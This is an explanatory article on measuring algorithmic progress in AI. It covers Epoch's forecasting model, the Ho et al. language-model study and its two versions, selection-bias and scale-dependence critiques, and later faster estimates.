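Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Ajeya Cotra's forecast, and a later one by Tom Davidson, with newer estimates from Epoch. Both forecasters had assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, while the newer figure is about 200%. Without the discount, the nine-month estimate implies roughly 150% a year, which would have been much closer. This comparison concerns the efficiency of training existing kinds of models, so it doesn't show how quickly the compute needed for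 AGI is falling.

Epoch AI used the ImageNet result in its Direct Approach forecasting model, which projects the effective compute available each year and compares it with an estimate of what transformative AI would require. Until July 2023, the model's rate of algorithmic progress came from a poll of Epoch's staff. Epoch AI then replaced the poll with the ImageNet result, and the baseline is now 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78.

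The model multiplies this rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", which allows for faster or slower progress in potentially transformative systems than in computer vision. The multiplier's values come from another staff poll and have a median of about 0.66. This lowers the typical rate to about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving time of nearly 14 months. The model also caps the total gain from better algorithms, with a median cap of about 160,000-fold, and progress slows as it approaches that cap.

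The discount is therefore milder than Cotra's, but it is also based on judgement. There is some doubt about the baseline too, because the technical appendix gives its mean as 0.55 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.4, with a spread that matches the old staff poll almost exactly. With that baseline and the same multiplier, the typical halving time would be about ten months.

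## How the language-model study extended and changed the picture

In March 2024, researchers at Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in language models directly, instead of adjusting the rate for image classification. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) adapted the method of the ImageNet study. Erdil was also among its nine authors. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

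### A formula for predicting text

The estimate uses 231 language models with scores on at least one of three standard collections of text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Most scores come from published papers, and Ho and colleagues tested 25 models themselves. As in the ImageNet study, they used at most three models from any one paper.

Prediction loss replaces accuracy as the measure of performance. The formula takes the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which the ImageNet formula only approximated, and adds a yearly improvement to each term:

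loss = (A / parameters^α_param) × e^(−α_year × years) + (B / tokens^β_data) × e^(−β_year × years)

Only the coefficients A and B differ between the three text collections. Ho and colleagues left out the loss that would remain with unlimited resources because they could not estimate it well from their data. Including it made little difference to the halving time.

The language-model study uses parameters in place of compute, and calculates compute only at the end, using the approximation that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. Algorithmic progress therefore means getting better performance from each parameter or each token.

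Ho and colleagues compared about 90 specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation. Some allowed progress in only one of the two terms, for example, and others gave each text collection its own exponents. The preferred specification predicted held-out models almost as well as the best-performing specification did, with two fewer coefficients. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out data.

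A few specifications let the exponents change over time, so that the value of an innovation could depend on scale. They typically explained 88% to 91% of the variation. The data therefore provide little evidence about whether innovations save the same proportion of compute at every scale or save more in larger training runs.

### From the coefficients to a halving time

The calculation follows the ImageNet study's, but with two doubling times to combine. The preprint's coefficients give:

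| Resource | Benefit of more of it | Yearly improvement | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.693 × 0.068 / 0.004 ≈ 11.8 years |
| Data | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.693 × 0.040 / 0.036 ≈ 0.77 years |

Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add up:

1 / 11.8 + 1 / 0.77 ≈ 1.38 doublings of effective compute a year

That is one doubling every 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The preprint's headline figure of 8.4 months is the median across bootstrap resamples.

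On these figures, nearly all the progress came from better use of data, but the split is unreliable. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically significant on its own. Resamples that show fast progress in the use of parameters tend to show slow or negative progress in the use of data, and vice versa. The total is steadier because these errors partly cancel out. Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters.

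"Better use of data" also includes better data, because the formula counts tokens regardless of their quality. Later small-scale experiments suggest that data quality matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and datasets from different years and found that the improvement in datasets between 2019 and 2025 mattered more than the improvement in models.

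### Two versions of the result

The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS 2024 conference has different numbers from the preprint, and writers cite both.

| Version and specification | Halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred specification | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) |
| Preprint, ten best specifications | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) |
| NeurIPS, preferred specification | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) |
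| NeurIPS, all specifications | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (95%) |
| NeurIPS, abstract | about 8 months | 2 to 22 months (90%) |

The range in the NeurIPS abstract looks like a rounded version of the range for all specifications, although the abstract labels it 90% and the main text labels it 95%. A chart in the same paper swaps the two medians, giving 7.5 months for the preferred specification and 6.1 for the aggregate. In the NeurIPS fit, the yearly coefficient for parameters is −0.001, so the formula attributes all progress to data.

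According to Ho's newsletter post, updated data widened the interval. Parker Whitfill had also found a bug in the code, but it had little effect on the numbers. Ho still summarises the result as a threefold gain each year.

All these central estimates lie inside the ImageNet interval of 4 to 25 months. This agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would give, because the studies share a method and two authors. Ho and colleagues also quoted the ImageNet figure of nine months from the 2022 paper rather than re-estimating it. Both numbers remain in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 8.4 months and nine months side by side.

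Ho and colleagues also ran a check that needs no scaling formula, measuring how much less compute later models used to reach about the same loss as an older model. In the preprint, the compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's performance, every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. This confirms that progress was fast, but each comparison uses few models. The result also depends on which performance level is chosen as the target, which was Erdil and Besiroglu's objection to the 2020 measurement.

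### A smaller share for algorithms

The rate was similar to the ImageNet rate, but the division of credit changed. In the ImageNet study, algorithms accounted for roughly half of the improvement. For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% to algorithms and the rest to larger models and more data. Three of the preprint's comparisons show how much the share varies:

| Pair | Algorithms | Larger models and more data |
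|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 59% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 5% | 95% |

Recurrent networks read text one token at a time. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an improved recurrent network that was common before the Transformer. The NeurIPS version describes these shares as illustrative because they come from a single set of coefficients.

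Rapid growth in compute helps to explain why algorithms account for a smaller share of the progress, as it does in the later ImageNet comparisons. Training compute was doubling about every six months. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023 physical compute grew about a million-fold, while better algorithms had the same effect as a further 22,000-fold increase in compute.

The second number is an extrapolation and very sensitive to the doubling time. It corresponds to one doubling every 7.5 months for nine years. With the preprint's doubling time of 8.4 months, the total would be about 7,400-fold, and with nine months it would be about 4,100-fold. No comparison in the dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

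Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress had changed by estimating it separately before and after various dates. Progress appeared much faster after the start of 2017, but splitting the data at other dates showed little difference. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that they could easily have missed a smaller one with the data they had.

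### The value of the Transformer and of Chinchilla

Ho and colleagues also estimated the value of a single innovation, the Transformer, by adding a term that lowers the predicted loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The fitted reduction was 4.6%. Because loss falls very slowly as compute grows, achieving the same reduction without the Transformer would require 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This factor, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, equals nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. The NeurIPS version reports a gain of 9.6.

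The language-model study used a different method for Chinchilla, the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that developers should use more training data relative to model size than an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Comparing the two rules at different compute budgets, the preprint gives a gain of 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model from 2022. The NeurIPS version lowers these to 1.25 and 1.6. In both versions the gain grows with the size of the training run, whereas the main formula assumes that a year of progress brings the same proportional gain at every scale.

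### Selection bias

Whitfill examined another assumption, that every developer's algorithms are equally good in a given year. In reality, some developers are ahead of others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use based partly on how well their methods work.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The fit would then overestimate how much data helps, because it includes only the data. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the benefit of data, so progress would look too slow. If developers with better methods use less data, progress would look too fast.

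Whitfill considers it plausible that better algorithms go with more data, and also that they go with less. A company with strong data engineering may have large datasets and good algorithms, but a company with a clear lead in algorithms may not need to collect more data to stay ahead. In simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when better algorithms went with more data and at 93% when they went with less. Whitfill warns against taking these exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

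A rough comparison with experiments suggests that the language-model estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. When researchers trained models with the same algorithms and varied the amount of data, the exponent for data was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Using 0.37 instead, and leaving the yearly improvement unchanged, makes the estimated rate of algorithmic progress about nine times slower. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

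There is reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. In Whitfill's equations, selection that lowers the data exponent also raises the estimated yearly improvement, so both need correcting. With the preprint's coefficients, the full correction makes progress in the use of data negative if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew far faster. If data helped as much as an exponent of 0.37 implies, the growth of training sets alone would have lowered loss by more than it fell. These equations leave out the number of parameters and the irreducible loss, so they are only a rough check. Another explanation, offered by Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with very different exponents look alike.

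Whitfill's argument applies to almost all estimates from existing models, including the ImageNet one. The ImageNet formula assumes that all models from the same year have equally good algorithms, and it divides the yearly improvement by the benefit of compute. The true halving time was shorter than nine months if the teams that used the most compute also had the best methods, and longer if teams with better methods used less compute. Whitfill didn't estimate the size or direction of the bias for ImageNet.

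### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over an LSTM, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

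They then trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers with up to about 29 million. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Removing the modern components from the Transformer barely changed how it scaled.

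Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7-fold from switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data
- 2.6-fold from other innovations, whose value doesn't depend on scale

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in the ICML 2026 programme, reported a total gain of 6,930-fold.

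The total gain of 3,360-fold works out to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, with the compute needed halving about every 11 months. That rate is within the preprint's interval, so the disagreement is less about the pace for the largest models than about where the gains came from and who could benefit. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been only 20-fold, less than ten years of improvement under Moore's law.

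*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates the problem with an imaginary case. Developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then train larger and larger Transformers without improving the design. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times as great at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, a method like Epoch's could show a further tenfold gain in algorithms after 2018. It isn't certain how much of that gain would appear in the year term, because some could be attributed to compute. The ImageNet formula has the same weakness because it assumes that every design benefits equally from extra compute.

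The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

The experiments are much smaller than the training runs they are supposed to explain. Discussing an earlier version, Ho objected that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their result is to this extrapolation. When they changed the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

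*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides a partial counterpoint. It examines whether the benefit of compute, measured by scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning, changed over time in recent models. The benefit was higher in every later period than in the baseline of late 2022 to 2023, but no difference was statistically significant. All these periods came after the switch from LSTMs, so the result provides little evidence about the largest scale-dependent gain.

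### Faster estimates for newer models

Later estimates of progress are higher, but they measure something broader. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. It measured the benefit of compute by comparing models within the same family, which had the same algorithms and data. This avoids some of the selection problem, but only three families had enough data, and their results ranged from fourfold to 20-fold a year.

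Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked at the models that had used the least training compute to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median estimate of 16-fold algorithmic progress a year and a weighted average of 60-fold.

Both estimates use task scores instead of prediction loss, and both include some gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a more capable assistant. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study excluded post-training, and its data ended in 2023, before models trained to reason at length became common. The higher figures therefore don't show that the study's estimate for earlier models was too low.

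In his February 2026 newsletter post, Ho called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that scale-dependent innovations probably explain much of the measured progress. He still guessed that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He found this rate hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs and appeared almost six years apart, so the rate would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. Ho thinks much of that gain came from better data, including text that larger models generated to train smaller ones.
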